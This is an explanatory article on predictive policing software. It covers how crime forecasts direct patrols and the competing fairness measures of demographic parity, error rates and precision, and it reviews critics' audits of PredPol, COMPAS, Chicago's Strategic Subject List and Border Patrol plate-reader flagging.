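# Predictive policing and the choice between demographic parity and error rates

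## How crime forecasts direct patrols, and how their fairness is measured

Predictive policing uses statistical software to estimate where crime will happen, or who will commit it or be its victim, so that police can act beforehand. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a policy overview from July 2026, the term caught on in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, worked with federal officials on forecasting crime from data. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, paid seven agencies to develop models in 2009. Two years later it backed trials in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana.

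Crime clusters in a small number of places, and police marked those places on maps for decades before forecasting software automated the work. The software redraws the map for every shift.

Critics of predictive policing software mostly object to its sending patrols disproportionately to Black, Latino and poor neighbourhoods. In the argument over risk scores in courts, the central charge was that the scores wrongly marked Black defendants as dangerous more often than white defendants. Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024) noted this contrast in *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, writing that they knew of no critical paper arguing that patrol software has different error rates for different racial groups. Two of the five authors worked for SoundThinking, which sells such software. Testing their remark requires knowing how a forecast turns into a patrol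 and what each measure of fairness counts.

### From crime records to a ranked list

Place-based forecasting software ranks small areas of a city by expected crime so that police can patrol the highest-ranked ones. It first lays a grid over the city. PredPol, for years the best-known product, used boxes 500 feet (about 150 metres) on a side. The Shreveport police used boxes 400 feet on a side.

Every predictive policing system starts from police records of the type, place and time of past crimes. PredPol used little else. Einarsson and colleagues describe how ResourceRouter, SoundThinking's patrol software, also uses the season, the day and hour, holidays, the weather, coming events and the locations of liquor outlets. The models for four police agencies also used census figures, such as the poverty rate, the share of rented homes and the median household income, before the researchers altered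 them.

Recorded crime includes burglaries that victims phoned in and drug sales that officers came across on patrol, and the second kind depends on where officers were looking. A model that learns from crimes found on patrol can create a feedback loop by sending more patrols to the places where earlier patrols found crime. Vendors say they avoid this. PredPol said it did not use arrests, drug offences or traffic citations, according to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021). SoundThinking promises in its *ResourceRouter FAQs* to model only types of crime that the community typically calls in.

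Those are the companies' own descriptions, and other forecasters have chosen differently. The Shreveport model counted juvenile arrests over the previous six months and the residents of each box who were on probation or parole. Researchers forecasting serious violence have also found it useful to include disorderly conduct and public drunkenness, according to *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017). Police presence strongly affects how many of those offences are recorded.

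Whatever data it uses, the software predicts the amount of crime in each box during the coming shift. It then ranks the boxes and flags as many as the department has officers to visit. A court could in principle rate every defendant low-risk, but a department with twenty patrols to assign gets twenty flagged boxes however much crime is predicted, so adding a flag in one district usually means removing one from another.

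### The self-exciting model

PredPol was one of the few vendors to publish its method, which it adapted from the study of earthquakes. A large earthquake makes further shocks nearby more likely for a while. Burglars, similarly, return to streets where they have succeeded, and a gang shooting can provoke a reprisal. The model therefore treats some crimes as background events and others as aftershocks of earlier crimes. For a single box, a simple version is

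λ(t) = μ + Σ θω · e^(−ω(t − tₖ))

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of crime in the box at time t, and μ is the box's constant background rate. The sum runs over all earlier crimes in the box, where tₖ is the time of the k-th crime. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly the effect fades. Fuller versions also spread the effect over distance, so that a burglary raises the rate in neighbouring boxes. Akpinar and colleagues note that the developers dropped the spatial part in field trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, England.

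Suppose box A has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day and box B a rate of 0.03, so B ranks higher. Then a burglary takes place in A. With θ at 0.2 and ω at 0.1 per day, the burglary adds 0.02 to A's rate, which rises to 0.04 and overtakes B's. A week later, about half of the increase has worn off, and A's rate is just under 0.03, slightly below B's. A patrol list built this way includes both places with a long history of crime and places where a crime has just occurred.

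Nobody observes which burglary triggered which, so the parameters must be estimated with an iterative procedure called expectation-maximisation. It starts from a guess at the parameters and calculates, for each pair of crimes, the probability that the earlier one triggered the later. It then re-estimates the parameters from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the values settle. The equation does not include race or income, but if recorded crime varies with the racial makeup of a city's neighbourhoods, the areas flagged will too.

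A simple model can forecast crime better than more elaborate ones. In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), researchers in Pittsburgh compared ten models on five years of crime reports and emergency calls. A moving average of past counts captured more crime on average than the other models, including self-exciting ones. The researchers used it to find chronic hot spots and a small neural network to find temporary ones. ResourceRouter instead uses decision trees and, according to SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Proactive Patrol*, a separate risk model for each type of crime.

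### What an officer does with a box

Santa Cruz, California, was the first US city to adopt a predictive policing programme, according to a local newspaper. Ferguson (2017) recounts in *Policing Predictive Policing* that its officers received a daily list of places to visit when they were not answering calls. The instruction has changed little since. In Worcester, Massachusetts, the local newsletter Worcester Sucks, in *What is ResourceRouter?*, quotes a police report that describes a box on the officer's computer screen that moves every eight hours. Officers on each of the city's 20 routes visit their box three times a shift for 15 minutes.

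The 15-minute visit comes from a 1995 study by the criminologist Christopher Koper, who found that stops of 10 to 15 minutes deterred the most crime. ResourceRouter displays a timer and, after an officer visits a box, blocks that box for a set period so that the officer has to go elsewhere. The forecast does not determine what officers do during the visit. They may sit in a parked car, talk to shopkeepers or stop people on the street. Pittsburgh's police had a policy of talking with residents on such patrols and avoiding zero-tolerance enforcement.

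Officers may not visit every box the software flags. PredPol recommended that they spend their free time in flagged boxes, but The Markup could not establish whether they did, and few departments answered the question (*Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*, 2021). PredPol uses the term "dosage" for a record of when officers visited a box and how long they stayed. Without that record, an auditor can study only the software's recommendations.

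### Forecasts about people

Person-based forecasting scores or lists people as likely offenders or victims. According to Ferguson, analysts in Chicago and New Orleans mapped shootings and the social ties among the people involved, to reach likely shooters and victims before the next attack. The police chief of Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, said in 2013 that his department could name its top 300 offenders and would concentrate on them wherever they lived.

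The difference between scoring people and flagging places matters considerably for fairness. A person who is scored has a known race and a later record against which the score can be checked, much as with a score used in court. A flagged box contains residents, shop staff and passers-by, all of whom may meet the patrol, although the forecast isn't about any one of them.

### Vendors and products in 2026

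The Los Angeles police began using PredPol in 2011, the year it launched, and dropped it in 2020. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, counted about 38 cities using the software in 2021, when the company renamed itself Geolitica. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter and best known for microphones that detect gunfire, hired Geolitica's engineers. It was also acquiring Geolitica's patents and customers, according to a WIRED report quoted in Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas By Acquiring Predictive Policing* (2023). In 2018, SoundThinking had bought HunchLab, a PredPol competitor that became the basis of ResourceRouter.

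SoundThinking still sells ResourceRouter, but the product is no longer central to its business. In the company's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the chief executive's letter to shareholders bases its strategy on four product lines, which do not include ResourceRouter. Atlas of Surveillance's *Worcester Police Department* entry lists Worcester as a user, and a police commander in South Bend, Indiana, endorses the product in the vendor's advertising. Larger data platforms now offer forecasting too. Spitler (2026) writes in *Fighting Pre-Crime?* that Palantir has sold police the latest version of its Gotham platform with assurances that it can pinpoint likely crime locations. At a workshop recorded in National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), one speaker expected place-based tools to become an integral part of general police software, which would make them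 harder to count and audit.

The UK government is paying teams from business, universities and elsewhere to develop a map showing where crime is concentrating. It put in an initial £4 million, set a deadline of April 2026 for prototypes, and wants the map to operate across England and Wales by 2030.

Predictive policing is also still used on individuals. In September 2026, Techdirt relayed a finding by the news site 404 Media that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime.

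### Five measures of fairness

To measure whether a place-based forecast is fair to a group, an analyst must first link groups to boxes on the map, usually with census data. The analyst can compare whole districts that differ in race or income. Another method splits each flag among the box's residents, so a flagged box whose population is 60 percent Latino counts as 0.6 of a flag for Latino residents.

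An invented city has two districts, North and South, each with half of the population and 500 boxes. The software flags 50 boxes for a shift, and afterwards someone learns exactly where crime took place. No box has more than one crime.

| District | Flagged, crime | Flagged, no crime | Not flagged, crime | Not flagged, no crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 16 | 24 | 24 | 436 |
| South | 4 | 6 | 6 | 484 |

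Demographic parity is the standard that groups should be flagged or patrolled in proportion to their share of the population. North has half of the residents but 40 of the 50 flags, so this forecast fails the standard. An auditor could determine this before the shift began, using only a map of the flags and a census. Merging the last four columns into two, flagged and not flagged, would not change the result.

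Under the crime benchmark, patrols should be proportional to the amount of crime in a place rather than its population. North had 40 of the 50 crimes and received 40 of the 50 flags, so the same forecast meets this standard exactly. To apply it, the auditor needs a crime total for each district, but not the location of each crime within it. A large enough survey of victims could supply these totals without police data.

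The remaining measures compare the forecast with the outcome in each box. The false-positive rate is the share of boxes without crime that the forecast flagged. It is 5.2 percent in North (24 of 460) and 1.2 percent in South (6 of 490). The false-negative rate is the share of boxes with crime that the forecast missed. It is 60 percent in both districts (24 of 40 in North and 6 of 10 in South). Precision is the share of flagged boxes where the predicted crime occurred. It is 40 percent in both districts, so the forecast satisfies predictive parity, which means equal precision across groups.

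A forecast can have both low precision and a low false-positive rate. Here 60 percent of the flags were wrong, yet the false-positive rate is nowhere above 6 percent, because its denominator is the very large number of boxes where no crime occurred. Since most boxes see no crime on a given shift, the false-positive rate also rises and falls almost in proportion to the number of flags. North has four times as many flags as South and a false-positive rate a little over four times as high. Objecting to unequal false-positive rates in this city is therefore nearly the same as objecting to unequal patrols.

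These results arise from a difference in base rates. The base rate is the share of boxes where crime occurs, which is 8 percent in North and 2 percent in South. When base rates differ, a forecast that has both hits and false alarms cannot equalise precision and both error rates across the two areas at once.

The box-by-box measures also differ in how much an auditor needs to know. To calculate precision, the auditor only needs to check the 50 flagged boxes in this city. The false-negative rate requires knowing about every crime, including those in the 950 unflagged boxes, and the false-positive rate requires knowing which boxes truly had no crime. In a real city, the closest substitute for this information is recorded crime, which omits crimes that victims did not report and police did not discover. Patrols can also distort the measures, because a patrol that deters a burglary makes a correct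 forecast look like a false alarm.

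## What public criticism has measured

In a paper posted in January 2024, Einarsson and colleagues write that critics of patrol software typically object in terms of demographic parity. They offer their remark about error rates as an example in the next sentence and cite nothing for it. They then adopt demographic parity for their own test, following recent work in the field, so they chose what to test for partly because of how they read the critics.

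SoundThinking, which employed two of the authors, benefits if nobody criticizes its product for unequal errors, which is a reason to check the remark. But the authors didn't pick an easy measure, because software that follows recorded crime will usually fail demographic parity in a segregated city.

The remark also covers only critical papers that the authors knew of, not criticism from newspapers, campaign groups or members of Congress. One 2021 paper is a near exception. In it, Akpinar and colleagues showed in a simulation that software can miss crime in districts whose residents report less of it. That is a difference in errors between places, though not between racial groups.

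### Criticism of patrol software

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado (2025) describes racial bias as perhaps the most pressing constitutional issue in police use of AI. It argues that police records reflect decades of disproportionate stops, searches and arrests in minority communities, and that software trained on these records creates a feedback loop. It cites research in which systems trained on drug arrests concentrated patrols in minority neighbourhoods.

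The best-known research of that kind is a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who compared patrols with estimated drug use. Using crime rather than population as the benchmark makes their criticism harder to answer. A police chief can respond to a comparison with population by saying that more crime happens in the places with more patrols, but that response fails if drug use is about as common elsewhere.

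A critic who shows that patrols are out of proportion to crime has also shown that the software makes mistakes, but not which group has the higher error rate. Suppose a victim survey finds 25 crimes in each of the invented city's two districts, while the software still puts 40 of its 50 flags in North. With at most one crime per box, at least 15 of North's flags must be wrong. South's 10 flags must miss at least 15 of its 25 crimes, so its false-negative rate is at least 60 percent. North's false-negative rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, because its 40 flags could have caught all of its crimes, some, or none.

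Some lawmakers have come close to alleging unequal errors. In January 2024, members of Congress led by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke asked the Justice Department to stop funding predictive policing. They wrote that the systems tend to predict too much crime in Black and Latino neighbourhoods and too little in white ones. This claim goes beyond demographic parity because it concerns opposite errors for different groups, but the lawmakers did not give error rates.

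Press investigations have relied more on population comparisons. The Markup's 2021 study of PredPol, for instance, compared the residents of heavily flagged areas with those of the rest of each city. Amnesty International UK took a similar approach in its February 2025 report on British police, *Automated Racism*. The report found that almost three-quarters of UK forces had used forecasting systems, and it called for a ban on them. It too warned of a feedback loop, which it traced to records such as stop and search, where Black people appear far more often than their share of the population.

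The remark mostly holds for place-based forecasting. Critics have counted patrols, residents and sometimes crimes. When they allege mistakes, they infer them from biased data rather than comparing flagged boxes with what happened there.

### The court score that critics tested for errors

The contrasting case is COMPAS, a score that the company Northpointe sold to courts to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They checked who faced new charges over the following two years, the same test Northpointe had used for its own product.

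"Machine Bias" opens its argument about error rates with two people. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18 when she and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter and tried to ride off on them. She had a juvenile record of misdemeanours, and the risk-assessment software gave her a score of 8, which meant high risk. Vernon Prater, who is white, had shoplifted tools from a hardware store. He had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and he got a 3. Two years later Borden, a false positive, had no new charges, while Prater, a false negative, was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

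The full data showed the same pattern. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants as lower risk. The overall error rate was about the same for both groups, so an audit that counted only total errors would have missed these differences.

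Angwin and colleagues also tested whether criminal history explained the difference. They controlled for each defendant's record, later offending, age and sex, and found that Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to receive a higher score for future crime of any kind and 77 percent more likely to receive a higher score for future violent crime.

Northpointe disputed the analysis and argued that its scores were equally precise for both groups. Both sides could be right about their own measure because the two groups had different rearrest rates.

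The journalists could do this work because courts score individual defendants, each of whom had a recorded race, a score dated before the outcome, and a criminal record that anyone could check two years later. Defendants scored as low-risk had these records too, so the journalists could also calculate false-negative rates. However, the outcome was recorded crime, so a defendant who committed a burglary and wasn't caught counted as not having reoffended.

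### Police lists of people

Critics could have repeated ProPublica's test on person-based forecasting, and Chicago was the best place to do it. Its Strategic Subject List scored people from 0 to 500 on their probability of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. According to the Chicago Police Department's public data page, *Strategic Subject List*, the Illinois Institute of Technology created the algorithm, which used eight attributes that did not include race or sex.

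The Chicago Sun-Times obtained a version of the list in 2017 after a long legal fight. According to *Chicago police department defends use of watch list* (Associated Press, 2017), the newspaper found that about half of the people at the top of the list had never been arrested for illegal gun possession. Of the 153 people the software rated at greatest risk, 20 had never been arrested for a gun crime or a violent crime. A police spokesman replied that such people could still be in danger if, for example, they belonged to a gang or had already been shot.

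A second analysis, *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (Posadas, 2017), came from Upturn, a group that studies technology and civil rights. It counted 398,684 people in the data, of whom 287,404 scored above 250, the level at which the police said they paid closer attention. About 127,500 people had never been arrested or shot, and roughly 89,000 of them were above the cutoff. These counts imply that 70 percent of the people with no arrest or gunshot wound scored above the cutoff, compared with 73 percent of everyone else, so it barely distinguished between the two groups. Age alone accounted for about 89 percent of the variation in scores, so the list largely ranked people by how young they were.

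These findings suggest that the police were watching a great many people for little reason, but they compare scores with people's pasts. Measuring false-positive rates requires comparing scores with what happened next, as ProPublica did. Chicago's scores did not separate likely victims from likely shooters, so if a 19-year-old without a record scored 400 and was shot the following month, the forecast was correct. An officer who treated that 19-year-old as a suspect would still be making a mistake, but comparing scores with shootings would not detect it.

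Posadas cites one comparison of the forecast with later events, a New York Times analysis of gun violence in 2016. The Chicago police had said that the roughly 1,400 people at the top of the list drove the city's gun violence, but the analysis found that they were involved in less than 20 percent of it. The remaining share, more than 80 percent, resembles a false-negative rate because it involved only people lower on the list or not on it. The figure covers the whole city, and neither Posadas nor the Associated Press gave any of these results separately by race.

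At least one person tried to get the data for that comparison. The public-records request, published by MuckRock as *Algorithm that determines who ends up on the strategic subjects list*, was for the race of 5,000 people on the list and any new charges against them over the next two years, the same length of time ProPublica used. If all 5,000 had high scores, the data would have been enough to calculate precision for each racial group, but calculating a false-positive rate would also have required data on people with low scores.

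Even with those records, the test would have been harder than in Broward County. Police might visit a high-scoring person, and a visit could prevent a shooting or lead to an arrest that would not otherwise have happened. Chicago's police reportedly made more than 1,400 such visits between 2013 and 2016 to warn people about the consequences of violence and offer help. Posadas notes that commanders told officers not to mention scores in their arrest reports, which made it difficult to tell whether a score had changed how an officer treated someone.

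Amnesty's 2018 report *Trapped in the Matrix* examined the Gangs Matrix, a London Metropolitan Police database that listed suspected gang members and gave each a score for the risk of violence. The report noted that 78 percent of the people listed were Black, while the police force's own figures showed that Black people made up 27 percent of those responsible for serious youth violence. This crime benchmark is a more demanding test than a comparison with London's population, which was about 13 percent Black, but it does not show how many people of each race were listed by mistake. The 27 percent is also only a rough guide to what an accurate list would contain, because gang membership and youth violence are different things.

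Critics of the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, focused on how deputies treated the people on its list. The office scored residents by their criminal histories and sent deputies to the homes of those it considered likely to offend again. The Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020 that deputies returned repeatedly without a warrant or evidence of a new crime, questioned relatives, and wrote citations for things like overgrown grass. The newspaper also found that property crime had fallen in Pasco, but had fallen in neighbouring jurisdictions too. Residents sued, and in a 2024 settlement the sheriff's office admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights. The case concerned visits and harassment that would have been unlawful even if every person on the list had gone on to commit a crime.

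### Drivers flagged by the Border Patrol

Recent reports on the US Border Patrol contain much more about mistaken suspicion. In an Associated Press investigation, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) describe a system that monitors millions of drivers. Cameras read licence plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents may then alert local police, who use a minor traffic violation as grounds for a stop. Drivers have attracted suspicion for using back roads, renting a car or making a short trip to the border region.

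In 2022, sheriff's deputies stopped Alek Schott, a Houston man, at the Border Patrol's request. He had driven to a town near the Mexican border, stayed overnight in a hotel and gone to a business meeting. The deputies held him by the road for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. The deputy who had stopped him then said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens."

Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo drove for a company that carries packages to Mexico. A local officer stopped him in Texas for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone, after the Border Patrol suggested that his truck might contain contraband. The search turned up thousands of dollars in cash but no contraband, and the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering. His employer said that the money came from customers in Latino communities who usually pay in cash. Ethnicity matters here because a payment habit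 common in one community looked like evidence of a crime. Prosecutors brought no charges, and the employer estimated his legal costs at $20,000.

These are complaints about false alarms, and the dispute over how often they happen is about precision. A former agent in California told Tau and Burke that the programme found contraband in 85 percent of cases once he had learned to recognise suspicious patterns. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. Schott's lawyers treated the deputy's remark as evidence that his department finds nothing in most of its searches. None of these is a measured rate. The agent was describing his own experience, the deputy may have been speaking of all roadside searches, and nobody outside the government knows how many drivers the system has flagged.

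Four days after the investigation appeared, Senator Markey's office (2025) sent a list of questions to US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency. Markey asked for the results of any accuracy tests done before or after the system went into use, how many flags had led to stops or arrests, and how many flags the agency had later found to be incorrect or unjustified. Full answers would allow a rough estimate of the system's precision. He did not ask for any of the figures by race, and the civil-liberties concerns in his letter were about privacy, abortion patients, journalists and activists.

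Later reports make the same argument. The national ACLU objected that the programme targets innocent people and that the public knows little about how the government picks them. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, the 2026 report on stops prompted by financial data, makes a similar point. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) adds that in September 2025 an officer pulled over a woman on a road trip through several states and told her that her driving pattern was suspicious. He also lists similar stops in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin. Neither he nor the ACLU compares mistaken stops by race.

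Such a mistake is easier to prove when a system identifies someone than when it predicts something about them. Laperruque mentions three people who spent months in jail after a wrong face-recognition match, in cases reported over the past year. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that also represents Schott, keeps a catalogue of stops that followed errors by licence-plate cameras. In one, police in Lexington, Kentucky, came to an innocent couple's home at night with guns drawn because a camera had confused their truck with another. A man in North Carolina disproved an accusation of reckless driving with a receipt from a fast-food restaurant. Schott could not have cleared himself this way, because he had made the trip that the Border Patrol thought suspicious. Only the search could show that the suspicion was unfounded, and by then he had spent an hour at the roadside.

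Critics do focus on mistakes when software singles out individuals. An innocent driver who is flagged can sue or talk to a reporter, but nobody has an obvious complaint when software wrongly flags a box on the map. Critics of the Border Patrol mostly argue that its system is wrong about too many people, whereas ProPublica charged that COMPAS was wrong about Black defendants more often than about white defendants. To make the same charge against the Border Patrol, someone would need the race of the drivers it flagged and the results of the searches.

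### Critics who want the systems gone

Some objections would remain even if every error rate were equal. Markey asked the agency for accuracy figures, but in the same letter he told it to stop using plate readers and predictive algorithms immediately. His main objection was that the government tracks ordinary people's movements at all. A more accurate algorithm would spare some innocent drivers a search, but it would need the same cameras and records of everyone's journeys.

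In its 2018 report *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in Los Angeles, called for the city to dismantle predictive policing. The coalition regards police surveillance as itself a harm to Black, Latino and poor residents. On that view, dividing patrols equally would spread the harm to more people, and a lower error rate would mainly make the programme look more respectable.

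This position avoids a weakness of error rates, which are usually calculated as if police records were the truth about crime. However, it does not help a city choose between two patrol plans. A city that gives up forecasting software still has to decide where to send its officers, and a commander working from memory or a paper map can send them to the same streets. The coalition wants to reduce policing itself, so it disagrees with a vendor about how many patrols there should be, which an audit of a forecast cannot settle.

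## Audits of forecasts that police departments received

PredPol did not publish its forecasts, so for years outsiders could study them only by running the company's algorithm on crime records they had collected themselves. Gizmodo, a technology news site, found a link on the Los Angeles police website to an unprotected server holding the maps that PredPol had sent to its customers. Reporters from Gizmodo and The Markup downloaded 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions. They kept the US police agencies with at least six months of data and dropped predictions from outside the dates when each agency used the software. That left 5.9 million predictions for 38 cities and counties, made between February 2018 and January 2021.

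### Who lived in the flagged areas

Each prediction flagged one box for one shift. The reporters matched every box to a census block group, a cluster of city blocks with 600 to 3,000 residents, because this was the smallest area with recent figures on race and income. In each jurisdiction, they ranked the block groups by number of predictions and called the top 5 percent the most-targeted and the bottom 5 percent the least-targeted. The top 5 percent was a single block group in the smallest jurisdictions and 125 in Los Angeles.

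They then compared each racial group's share of the population in those areas with its share in the whole jurisdiction, a test of demographic parity.

| Residents | Jurisdictions (of 38) where their share was higher in the most-targeted areas | Jurisdictions where their share was higher in the least-targeted areas | Median correlation with number of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 | 6 | 0.16 |
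| Latino | 21 | 7 | 0.14 |
| White | 8 | 28 | −0.26 |

The Markup's main finding was that in at least 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted areas had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction overall. A jurisdiction counted if either group's share was higher, so this total is higher than the count for either group alone. The figure for white residents is easier to interpret. If PredPol had picked block groups at random, the white share of the most-targeted areas would have been above the jurisdiction's average in roughly half of the jurisdictions, but it was above average in only 8.

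The last column uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare two rankings of the same block groups, one by number of predictions and the other by a demographic group's share of residents. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The reporters calculated it for each jurisdiction and took the median. They acknowledged that the correlations were low and varied widely between jurisdictions. In a typical jurisdiction, race was a poor guide to how many predictions an ordinary block group would get, even though the block groups with the most predictions were usually less white than the rest.

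The median correlation between predictions and the share of households earning less than $45,000 a year was 0.27, slightly stronger than for any racial group. The reporters calculated the correlations for race and income separately, so their results don't show whether race was related to the predictions among equally poor neighbourhoods.

A block group is much larger than a box, which may have hidden some of the pattern. The reporters checked this with older census figures for single blocks, using 135 block groups whose population had changed little since 2010, only about 2 percent of the block groups in the data. In 89 of them, the block with the most predictions had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the median block. In one majority-white block group in Northridge, Los Angeles, every prediction fell on a block where almost all the residents were Latino.

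Some places received very many predictions. One block group in Jacksonville, Texas, with 1,810 residents, had 12,187 in nearly two years, or 19 a day. PredPol said the Jacksonville police had set up too many shifts by mistake and so received repeat predictions. The Markup kept the data because the police had received those predictions.

Ten jurisdictions did not show the same trends in race and income. The reporters found that many of the boxes in Farmers Branch, Texas, covered shopping-centre car parks, sports fields and businesses in affluent white neighbourhoods. In Piscataway, New Jersey, many predictions were for drunk driving and other traffic offences on main roads. The audit had assigned all of these to the people who lived nearby. This reasonably explains the exceptions, but the same problem could affect the results for jurisdictions that did fit the trends. The audit also counts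 a flagged car park in a Latino neighbourhood as a flag on its residents, regardless of who parks there.

### The dispute over crime rates

Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, replied that the software had no information about who lived where. He said that if some areas received more boxes, it was because their residents reported more crime. He was rejecting population as the standard in favour of something close to the crime benchmark, using recorded crime as a proxy for all crime. Similarly, he said the company had not adopted a more even version of the algorithm, which its founders had tested on data from Indianapolis, because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

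The Markup answered that crime is recorded unevenly. According to the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, victims reported only 40 percent of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes to police in 2020, and white victims of violence were less likely to report it than Black or Latino victims. People earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12 percent less often than people earning $25,000 or less. Officers, rather than victims, had reported some of the incidents in police departments' data feeds. Four agencies also used the software to predict drug crimes, against the company's advice, and it made nearly 9,600 such predictions in Piscataway.

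The journalist Jesse Singal objected in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims* that this answer overlooked how much larger the racial gap in crime was than the gap in reporting. Between 2006 and 2010, Black victims reported 54 percent of the violent crimes against them, and white victims reported 46 percent. But in 2008 Black Americans were more than twice as likely as white Americans to be victims of a completed violent crime, according to a survey of the public that did not depend on police records. Between 2000 and 2019 they were 5.6 times as likely to be murdered. Singal argued that an accurate forecast would therefore predict more crime in poorer and Blacker neighbourhoods.

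In his figures, the survey rates for completed violent crime are 10.1 for Black Americans and 4.6 for white Americans, a ratio of 2.2. If each group reported crimes at the rates above, the ratio in police records would be about 2.6, so unequal reporting would exaggerate a real difference rather than create one.

That answers the suggestion that reporting habits alone produced the pattern, but it does not show that PredPol's flags were in proportion to crime. The figures are national and cover violence, while PredPol also forecast burglary and car theft for particular blocks. Nobody in this exchange compared the flags with the amount of crime in each block group. The Markup came closest, comparing them with arrests in the 11 jurisdictions whose police supplied the records. In all 11, the most-targeted areas had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole, and in Salisbury the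 rate was nearly seven times as high. The higher rates could be due to more crime, as MacDonald could argue, or to a history of closer policing, as his critics could.

Singal also complained that the reporters had not checked whether the software worked. He quoted a sentence from late in their article, "We did not try to determine how accurately PredPol predicted crime patterns," and wrote that they would surely have said so if something about the data had made such a check impossible. In the methodology they published alongside the article, the reporters did write that they were "unable to investigate" accuracy, and that almost every police department had refused to tell them how officers responded to the predictions.

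Surya Mattu, one of the reporters, explained the choice of test in Hickey's interview *Surya Mattu and Aaron Sankin on the perils of crime prediction algorithms*. He said they could precisely measure only where the predictions fell and who lived there. He also granted that crime is not spread equally across a city. The reporters wanted to show that software can produce a racial pattern without using any data on race. Comparing the predictions with the population is enough to show this, but it doesn't establish that the pattern is a mistake.

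Singal also objected to the word "targeted", which implies that a patrol harms the people it visits. He cited a Gallup poll from the summer of 2020, taken soon after a police officer killed George Floyd, in which 81 percent of Black Americans and 83 percent of Hispanic Americans wanted the police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did. Mattu's colleague Aaron Sankin conceded to Hickey that some residents want more officers and others want fewer, but said people can only have that argument if they know the software is in use. Activists in at least six of the cities had not known about it.

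### Checking the forecasts in Plainfield, New Jersey

Two years later the reporters tested the forecasts' accuracy in one city, Plainfield, which has about 54,000 people. They needed dosage records of police visits so they could exclude boxes where a patrol might have prevented a crime. Only two of the 38 jurisdictions supplied any, and those from Portage, Michigan, covered two days. Plainfield supplied months of records, but they showed so few visits that The Markup at first assumed they were incomplete. Just before the 2021 article came out, officials explained that the police had rarely, if ever, used the software to direct patrols. The records were accurate, and with so few patrols following the forecasts, the test was unlikely to be distorted by crimes that patrols had prevented.

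A Plainfield sergeant quoted on PredPol's website gave a different account. He said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes and recalled a robbery ten feet from a prediction. A captain told The Markup that he did not know of the incident.

Between 25 February and 18 December 2018, the software made 23,760 predictions for Plainfield. The reporters removed the 129 that coincided with a visit, leaving 23,631. They counted a prediction as correct if the police recorded a crime of the predicted type inside the box during the shift, which lasted more than 11 hours. The reporters enlarged each box to 600 feet on a side because the boxes on PredPol's maps were often slightly off-centre. This change could only raise the software's measured accuracy.

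| Type of crime | Predictions in unvisited boxes | Crimes recorded | Crimes anticipated | Predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 | 0.6% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 | 0.1% |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | 336 | 34 | under 0.5% |

The last column is precision. The columns before it give the false-negative rate, which is 90 percent because the software missed 302 of the 336 crimes. Some crimes fell inside more than one prediction, so the 20 robberies and assaults account for 32 correct predictions.

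The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) highlights the software's low precision in its headline, but no forecast could have scored well on that measure because the software flagged about 80 boxes a day and Plainfield recorded about one relevant crime a day. Even if each of the 336 crimes had fallen in a separate flagged box, precision would have been only 1.4 percent. Unreported crime also lowers measured precision slightly. If victims reported 41 percent of violent crimes, the national figure that The Markup cites, and reporting rates were the same inside and outside the boxes, the true precision for robbery and assault would be about 1.4 percent instead of 0.6.

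The share of crimes anticipated is a better guide to whether the software predicted better than chance. The Markup wrote that it did slightly better than someone throwing darts at a map. The article gave no calculation, but a rough one is possible. Plainfield covers about six square miles, enough for some 465 of the enlarged boxes, and at any moment the software flagged about nine for robbery or assault. Boxes chosen at random would have matched about 2 percent of those crimes, while the software's boxes matched 14 percent. For burglary, random boxes would have matched about 3 percent, and the software's matched 7 percent. These estimates rest on only 28 crimes, but they suggest that the software predicted the locations of robberies better than chance.

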